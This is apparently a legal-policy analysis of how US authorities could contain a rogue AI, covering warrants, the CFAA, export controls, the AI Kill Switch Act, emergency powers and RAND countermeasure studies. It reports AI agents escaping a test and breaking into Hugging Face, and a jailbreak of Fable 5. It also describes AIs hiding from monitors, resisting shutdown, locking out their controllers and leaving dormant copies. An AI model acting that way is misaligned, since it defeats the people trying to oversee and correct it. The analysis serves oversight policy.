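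The copy on the developer's servers is the easiest to act against. The developer can shut it down at once or invite the FBI in. Customers' conversations may run on the same machines, so the developer should not give investigators everything that passes through them. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the FBI can seek an ordinary warrant from a judge in the district, though it could hardly take a data centre apart safely without the company's staff. Consent helps only if the developer knows that something is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that OpenAI missed several warning signs before its AI agents reached Hugging Face.

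The next copy is in a rented cloud account. Owning the weights would not give the developer the right to enter another company's computers. The cloud company can suspend the account if its contract allows this, and most such contracts forbid illegal use. If the AI broke into a real customer's account, the customer can also agree to the deletion, but there is no such customer if the AI opened the account under an invented name. If the cloud company refuses to act, the FBI can serve a warrant on it. The rule for damaged computers probably would not help, because an AI that pays for a server has not necessarily damaged it.

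A third company finds a copy on its network after a break-in, roughly as Hugging Face did. It can delete the copy, hire a security firm to delete it, or let the FBI help. If it refuses the FBI's help, perhaps to avoid publicity or to keep systems running that the FBI wants shut down, the FBI needs a warrant. An ordinary warrant is enough if the network is in one district.

The AI has also spread to several thousand home computers. Few of these could run a leading model, but they might store parts of one or run a smaller version. Every owner can consent, but the FBI would have to find and persuade each of them, and most would not know anything was wrong. The 2016 amendment fits this case well. The Justice Department treated the installation of unauthorized malware as damage to a router, and an unwanted AI would be damage in the same sense, so one judge could authorize the FBI to delete the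 copies in every district.

It does not apply to an owner who downloaded the AI deliberately and wants to keep it. Nobody has damaged his computer without authorization, and he will not consent. Officers would need some other crime to justify an ordinary warrant.

The last copy is on a server abroad. The CFAA can still protect that server, because the Act covers foreign computers that affect US commerce, and the host country's law almost certainly does too. Under the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, an American warrant reaches few places outside the judicial districts: US territories, diplomatic missions and the residences of mission staff. If an American cloud company owns the server, it may be able to delete the copy. Otherwise the FBI has to ask the foreign owner or police for help.

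| Where the copy is | Who can consent | Laws against reading its traffic | Laws against entering the machine or deleting the copy | Authority without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | Wiretap Act, pen/trap statute | CFAA | Ordinary warrant |
| Rented cloud account | The cloud company; the customer, if real | Wiretap Act, pen/trap statute | CFAA, Stored Communications Act | Warrant served on the cloud company |
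| Hacked company's network | The company | Wiretap Act, pen/trap statute | CFAA | Ordinary warrant |
| Home computers | Each owner | Wiretap Act, pen/trap statute | CFAA | Remote-search warrant if the damaged computers are in five or more districts |
| Server abroad | The owner, subject to local law | Mainly foreign law | Foreign law, and often the CFAA | Foreign police or courts |

Officers with a warrant to search a machine still need a wiretap order, or an exception to the wiretap rules, to record live conversations passing through it. The Constitution lets officers act without a warrant in an emergency, for instance to save a life, and this emergency power could also supply the lawful authority that section 1030(f) requires.

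### A warrant needs a crime

In the botnet cases, the government could point to human hackers, most of them working for China or Russia. A rogue AI may have no human culprit. This matters because officers can get a search warrant only for evidence of a crime, its proceeds, things that are illegal to possess, or things someone used or meant to use to commit it.

The offence behind most remote-deletion warrants applies to "whoever" knowingly transmits code or a command and intentionally damages a computer. Under federal law, "whoever" includes people and companies, but no court has held that it includes an AI. OpenAI said its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". If that is right, it is hard to say who intended the damage to Hugging Face. The lesser offences in the same section also require that someone intentionally accessed a computer.

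A prosecutor could justify a warrant early in an investigation, because probable cause does not require proof that a crime is more likely than not. On 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a human attacker, so a judge could reasonably have issued a warrant. Later, prosecutors might argue that employees who saw what the AI was doing and let it continue had committed an offence. But the case for a warrant weakens once the developer has shown convincingly that nobody directed the AI or knew what it was doing, because officials may then find it harder to name a crime.

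Civil injunctions do not solve the problem. The laws used against the GameOver Zeus botnet require prosecutors to show certain kinds of fraud or illegal interception. A bill in the 2021–22 Congress would have extended injunctions to damage affecting at least 100 computers in a year, but it would still have required an actual or imminent violation of section 1030(a)(5).

Authorities can act with consent, or enter in an emergency to save a life, whether or not there has been a crime. The counter-drone exemptions also generally require a credible threat rather than a crime. A police officer may jam a drone diving at a crowd without first deciding whether its pilot is a criminal or has merely lost control.

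### Speed, scale and borders

Getting the owner's consent is fast, and it would have been enough for everything that happened in July. It also works for most cloud accounts and hacked companies, whose owners usually want the intruder out. Without any new law, cloud companies can write into their contracts a right to shut down rogue software, and companies can agree in advance to let the FBI or a security firm into their networks.

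Warrants need not be slow either. The agent in the PlugX case swore his affidavit by telephone, and judges have let the FBI carry out such warrants at any hour. Finding the infected machines and testing a safe command probably took far longer than the court process. In July OpenAI's agents spread from a first foothold on Hugging Face's servers to several groups of its computers in about a day. An FBI team that took six weeks, as one did in 2021, would have acted long after the damage was done. An exemption would spare the FBI the application to a judge but not the weeks of technical work.

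Some incidents may leave no time even for a telephone call. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI could escape control faster than people can make decisions. For accidental incidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A developer can install them on its own servers, but the FBI could hardly get a warrant for one that covered other people's computers. Before anything had happened, it would have to describe those computers and show that they would probably be involved in a crime.

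Officials may also be unsure whether to act at all. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency, and warned that containment may fail if the AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it. Uncertainty about when to act would delay an exempt agency as much as one that needs a warrant.

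A warrant for several thousand home computers is no harder to write than one for several hundred, but removing a rogue AI from them would be harder if its copies differed. The PlugX warrants covered one version of the spyware, which contacted one address and obeyed a built-in command to delete itself. A rogue AI might have no such command, or might change its copies so that they no longer matched the warrant's description. The FBI could apply for a new warrant for each version, but its warrants would always lag behind the AI's changes.

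Incomplete removal would also be more serious with a rogue AI than it was with PlugX. Some computers probably remained infected after the PlugX operation, which was bad for their owners but did not undo the work on the others. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart itself once people relaxed their precautions. Deleting 95% of the copies of such an AI might achieve very little. No AI is known to have done this, and a copy that cannot find enough computing power is much less dangerous than one running in a data centre. But the FBI would need permission to keep searching for months, and 14-day warrants are poorly suited to that, even though judges repeatedly renewed the PlugX warrant.

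American law helps least with foreign servers. The PlugX operation succeeded because French police led it, and the FBI sent its commands only to computers in the United States. The 2016 amendment may help if the AI has hidden a server's location. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains that the amendment was meant to permit remote access even when investigators do not know where a device is. A judge could then authorize a search that turned out to have taken place in another country. Once investigators know the server is abroad, they need the host government's cooperation or a decision by the president to act without it. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI spread around the world would force states to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. A new exemption could protect an FBI agent from prosecution in the United States for deleting a copy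 in another country, but it could not make the deletion legal there.

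## Government orders to an AI's developer

The government can mostly avoid the laws on hacking and wiretapping by ordering the developer to shut down a rogue AI. If the AI runs on the developer's own servers, no official has to enter anyone's computer, so nobody needs a warrant or an exemption from the CFAA. Police do the same with drones when they find the pilot and tell him to land.

An order still needs a legal basis, because a company can refuse a request. The developer can obey only if it controls the AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first known use of export controls against a particular leading AI model came in June 2026. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would create a power specifically for AI.

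### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked most requests for such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to identify several software flaws.

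On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any of them access. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

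Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

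The two sides disagreed about the danger. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

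Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It complied, but warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model it tried could reproduce it, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic was checking claims made by critics of its own product, but other researchers could repeat the tests, and the results make the jailbreak look less alarming than Sacks suggested.

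The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

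Officials were worried about what people might do with the two models, neither of which was a rogue AI. But the same steps would also stop a rogue AI that ran only on its developer's servers. Anthropic took both models offline within hours, much faster than the FBI has removed malware from other people's computers.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without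 public consultation.

Anthropic was probably not exporting anything. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only answers to their prompts and never see the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the department said "potential access" to technology was not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

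Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory might collect a huge number of answers from a model and train its own model on them, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the regulations exclude a program's compiled code from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some answers, such as those that help carry out a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

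The order's reach is harder to defend, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, while the order also covered people such as Canadian accountants. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. The order's withdrawal a week later may have left the court with little to decide.

Members of both parties objected to the process too. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had bypassed the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences.

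Even if the order was lawful, export law is a poor tool against a rogue AI. It regulates who receives a technology, so officials can forbid little when an AI misbehaves on American servers with only American users. A licence requirement would also add little if an AI copied its weights to a server abroad. That would clearly be an export, but the requirement binds the company, which would already be trying to stop the AI.

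### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the letter to Commerce, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order them to shut those systems down.

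The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

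The revenue test is awkwardly worded. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover the newest models until they had been on sale long enough to meet the test. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted, so it had earned nothing the year before. The drafters presumably meant a company's large AI systems taken together. CISA could clarify this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

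The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
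- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

Only the second trigger requires any harm. An AI that hid a single action from its monitors would meet the third, though the order would have to be proportionate. But the incident must already have happened. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order merely because an AI seemed likely to escape, whereas an officer with a counter-drone exemption may act on a credible threat. This limit is less important than it might seem because concealment and disobedience would often come before serious damage.

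An order could require the company to stop the AI from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The bill also requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to make companies prepare milder steps, such as slowing the AI, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. The department only has to consider this graduated framework, although Lieu's office said in its press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill would "establish" one.

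Under the bill, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their agreement. The company must carry out the order, notify users as far as practicable, and preserve the AI's weights and operating records, so a shutdown would not delete the AI. CISA would check compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

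The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but it creates no crimes.

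It doesn't set aside any criminal laws either. It has no "notwithstanding" clause and does not mention the CFAA or the Wiretap Act. The shutdown itself needs no such clause because, as Anadolu Agency noted, Homeland Security would not get direct access to developers' servers.

The omission could matter afterwards, when CISA would verify compliance through audits, operating data, inspections or "other forensic review". An AI's records may contain customers' conversations, and the Stored Communications Act may prevent a developer from handing those over, even if CISA issues a subpoena. A careful developer would therefore remove the conversations or insist on a warrant. The bill also does not protect a company from customers who sue over an outage, though the company could cite the order in its defense.

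As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, the bill expires when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and the party won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could still veto the bill.

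Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes proposals from other members of Congress. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants officials to be able to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require AI companies to hold federal charters and would let inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

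### Which AI systems the bill would reach

The bill works best for a deployed commercial model. If a large company's AI disables a monitoring program while doing a customer's work, that is a covered incident, and the company can stop the AI on its own servers and ask its cloud partners to do the same. The main delay could come from reporting. A company has 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident to tell the department, while a local police department must report a drone takeover within 48 hours. An AI could do a great deal of damage before the Secretary knew an order was needed.

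The bill is much harder to apply to an unreleased model under test. The developer has not offered the model to outsiders or earned anything from it, so the developer may not be a covered company for that model. The exclusion for testing is a second obstacle. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyberattack test, might therefore fall outside the bill.

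They are right that it might. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment by the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. The exclusion is presumably meant to let researchers provoke bad behaviour safely, which is no reason to excuse an escape. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that the episode began in such a test. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment. The bill would also have to cover unreleased models explicitly.

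The bill fits the break-in poorly because its sponsors had written most of it before the incident became public. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. The incident may have helped the bill get attention. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both the break-in and the Anthropic dispute. The claim about the dispute is doubtful too. People had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything from its monitors or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

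Once a developer has openly published an AI's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download and run a copy. If the developer also sells access to the AI through its own service, the Secretary could order it to close that service, but everyone else's copies would keep running because the developer cannot shut them down. A large cloud company that earned enough from offering the same AI would also be a covered company and could get its own order, but thousands of small operators would not be covered. CISA may take published weights into account when it revises the definitions, but no definition can give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

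An order to the developer would help least against a stolen copy. If the AI obtained its own weights without permission, the fourth trigger would probably apply, and the Secretary could order the developer to shut down the original. That might prevent a second escape or disable a copy that depended on the original for instructions, but it would not stop a copy that could run independently on a thief's server. The thief is unlikely to be a covered company or to obey an order. Officials would then need the server owner's consent, a warrant or help from a foreign government.

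### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue that no law currently requires the makers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to turn them off. They also say that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law in June because the government had no proper power. The second argument is stronger, and even Anthropic accepted part of it, saying in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but support for an off switch is weak evidence about who should control it.

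Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reported "serious concerns" that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The date on the bill's text answers that complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the bill's main critic in the article, and his objections are harder to dismiss.

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop cyber intrusions and similar problems. He is right about stolen copies and published weights, but the events of June suggest that the government could act quickly enough against an AI on its developer's own servers, at least once officials know there is a problem. A hostile AI might resist, though. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its servers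 and locked its controllers out. A switch that was only software on those servers would then be useless, but the company could still cut the power if it had prepared to do so. The bill leaves such details to CISA.

He also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop trying to do better. Companies can already neglect their shutdown systems, so a minimum standard need not make those systems worse. But the bill could still give false assurance, because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability without expressly requiring them to test it, and the audits it prescribes come only after an emergency order. CISA could investigate earlier or require drills in its rules. If it did neither, a shutdown system might not be properly tested until an emergency.

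Thierer's strongest objection is that a government kill switch over communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". According to the article, an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed partly over fears for free speech. The bill's triggers are broad enough to justify the worry. AI systems often pursue slightly different goals from the ones their developers intended, so an official who disliked a company could probably find a covered incident. The company would have to obey while it appealed, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

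Supporters can reply that the government already has a less restrained power under export law. In June it used a private letter to act against one company, and according to Rozenshtein it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The bill would at least require a specific incident, consultation, a report to Congress and a proportionate response. But it would leave the export power in place, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A Secretary who could not show a covered incident might ask Commerce to send another letter, so the bill's safeguards would restrain the government much better if Congress also limited the use of export law against AI developers.

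## Whether AI countermeasures need exemptions agency by agency

An order to the developer does not remove copies of an AI from other people's computers. Officials would have to act on those computers directly, which may fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Wiretap Act, the pen/trap statute and the Stored Communications Act. Congress could exempt one agency at a time, as it did with drones, or pass a single emergency law for the whole government. It could also leave the law unchanged, and officials would rely on warrants, consent and orders to developers. Several researchers, many of them at the think tank RAND, put preparation and prevention first because they expect the available countermeasures to work badly.

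The comparison with drones, the case for agency-by-agency exemptions and the case for relying on existing law are all inferences from the wording of the statutes and from what happened under them. They are not taken from the researchers and politicians named below.

### Exemptions for named agencies

Congress itself chose this approach for drones. In 2017 it passed over the Defense Department's request to exempt every executive department at once.

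An AI version of the drone exemption might start with the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It would let their trained staff, "notwithstanding" the four laws above, find copies of a rogue AI, read the messages between them, warn the computers' owners, cut the copies off from the network and delete them. Congress could attach conditions it already uses for drones, such as requiring a credible threat, a deadline for deleting private messages and a report after each operation.

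CISA would gain the most from an exemption, because the CFAA's exception does not cover it. The FBI would mainly gain legal certainty. Legal confusion kept some airports from installing even drone detectors, and a government lawyer with an hour to decide whether a federal agent could enter a third party's server would probably be just as cautious.

With a short list of permitted acts, Congress could also check afterwards whether an agency had kept to it. But granting exemptions agency by agency is slow. The military got its drone exemption in 2016, and local police didn't get theirs until 2025. A rogue AI could keep spreading while agencies waited for their exemptions.

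### One emergency law for the whole government

Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, explains the usual case for emergency powers. Congress cannot always act quickly or flexibly enough, so it gives the president more legal authority until the emergency passes or Congress has time to legislate. That reasoning applies to a rogue AI, which could appear in a hospital, a bank and a military contractor on the same day. A single law would cover every agency from the start, and its powers could be unavailable until the president declared an emergency.

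Some politicians and campaigners want part of this. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, urged the next Congress to pass that bill and an AI Incident Reporting Act. But the Kill Switch Act deals only with companies' own systems, so a law that let officials enter private computers would go much further than Lieu has proposed.

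Goitein is also wary of emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use standby powers in 137 provisions of law, some of which she says have "alarming potential for abuse". Her examples include powers to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to shut down or take over communications facilities.

The main communications power is section 606 of title 47, which is also the nearest thing to an existing emergency law against a rogue AI. The U.S. Code text gives the president these powers:

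| Subject | What must exist first | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority messages | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers put essential messages ahead of others |
| Radio | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend FCC rules, close stations, or let a department use or control them |
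| Wires | A proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to wire facilities, until six months after the war or threat ends at the latest |

If the president proclaimed a national emergency over a rogue AI, he could close radio stations, which probably include mobile phone masts. The emergency alone would not let him close fibre-optic cables, which carry most internet traffic, because the power over wires requires a war or threat of war. A U.S. Congress report on the bill that added this power describes the same limit. It would be hard to argue that an AI acting for no government meets that requirement.

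It is also unclear how far the section applies to the internet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the section "rarely (if ever) invoked". It has been used at least once, because notes in the U.S. Code list an order on the use and control of radio stations dated 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the FCC, said nobody had directly applied the section to the internet, but that a president would need only his attorney general's opinion to do so. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* suggests that the FCC may have strengthened the president's claim by asserting its own power to regulate internet providers.

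Even on the broadest reading, section 606 lets the government cut connections or take them over, but does not authorize officials to search a home computer or delete what they find there. Its only waiver of criminal penalties protects carriers that give priority to the president's chosen messages. In an early opinion on the radio power, the Justice Department advised that the president could stop harmful messages from leaving the country. But it noted that another section of the same Act barred people from intercepting messages and divulging them without the sender's permission.

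### Relying on existing law

Warrants, consent and orders to companies have a better record than section 606. Judges have issued warrants letting the FBI delete malware from thousands of private computers, consent would have been enough at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a government letter.

Differences between drones and AI also favour relying on existing law rather than new exemptions. Only the pilot could consent to the interception of a drone's signals, and the pilot was often the suspect. Police might also have only seconds to act. The owner of an infected computer is usually a victim who wants the AI gone. Clearing thousands of computers takes weeks, which leaves time to ask a judge for approval, and a judge's review beforehand protects innocent owners better than an agency's report afterwards.

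Older laws on directing industry are less promising. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the president broad power to direct companies for national defence. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded. An analysis in Lawfare describes the Act's main powers as "designed for steel mills and tank factories", so they are poorly suited to disputes over AI safeguards. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the latest extension that Lawfare mentions ran through September 2026.

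Existing law still has gaps, mainly because a warrant requires a crime and a rogue AI may have no human culprit. Congress could fix much of this without a drone-style exemption by allowing warrants against software that is spreading without permission.

### RAND's study of three global countermeasures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considered an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examined three measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialized AI.

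The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space to create a pulse that damages electronics on the ground. At its peak the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, but a metal-sided building without windows would weaken it tenfold. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Vermeer identified four assumptions behind this option:

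- The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics the AI needs.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate against what looked like a first strike.

He doubted that all four would hold.

An internet shutdown could stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating, but the internet can't be turned off from a single point. Officials could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of these operators are outside the United States. They could also shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers are based in the United States. However, stored records would keep many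 lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links. All of these methods would work only if the AI could not find another route. Even then, they would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt down its copies without the internet.

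Vermeer also considered two kinds of specialized AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer suspected that making a hunter/killer capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent might conflict with keeping it under human control. Its advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. He thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

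Vermeer concluded that existing tools might not offer effective solutions, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention was therefore essential. These conclusions are reasonable for the case he studied, but he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thought would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets. So his study gives little reason to neglect the law on smaller incidents.

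Other researchers also emphasize preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes.

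The government needs legal powers as well as preparation. In one scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on a dangerous AI and secure its weights within 48 hours. If the company refused, officials would need a law that let them act anyway, and a drill would be a good way to find out whether they had one.

### RAND's simulated crisis meeting

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, so the exercise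 is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Mobilizing against China would make it very difficult to cooperate closely with it, so they wanted a faster way to trace attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

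This affects how Congress should word an exemption. If officials could act only against a "rogue AI", they would have to wait until they knew they faced one. Finding that out took four days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The drone exemptions avoid this problem because an officer judges the threat, regardless of who the pilot is. An exemption for AI could likewise depend on what the software is doing. The wire power in section 606 has the opposite fault, because a president could invoke it more easily if he blamed China than if he knew that an AI had acted alone.

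The participants also wanted a way to counterattack and rules of engagement for novel threats. That comes close to asking for an exemption, though they were unsure how best to attack an AI.

### Which gaps in the drone laws would recur

Congress did not exempt local police until 2025 and still has not exempted the owners of stadiums and power plants. A similar gap would matter more with AI, because much of the expertise is in private companies. An exemption for the FBI alone would not let OpenAI's engineers follow their agents into another company's servers. To use that expertise without giving every company a right to hack back, Congress could let exempt agencies use trained contractors, as it does for the military's counter-drone work.

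If Congress copied the drone exemptions' list of laws for use against rogue AI, it would include two aircraft laws that hardly matter and omit the Stored Communications Act. In 2025 it similarly left out the law against jamming, and the FCC had to find a disputed workaround. Setting aside all of title 18 would prevent such surprises, but would also lift laws that have nothing to do with computers.

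Congress wrote the early drone exemptions around places such as missile bases and courthouses. An AI can attack a power station from a rented server hundreds of miles away, so an exemption that covered only the station's network would let officials remove the AI from that network but not from the server. To cover the server, Congress would have to tie the exemption to the threat rather than the place, as it largely did for local police when it added "people" to the list of things they could protect.

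That would remove an important limit on where officials could go, so they would need another check. One possible model is the pen/trap statute's emergency rule, which lets senior officials act first and seek a court order within 48 hours.

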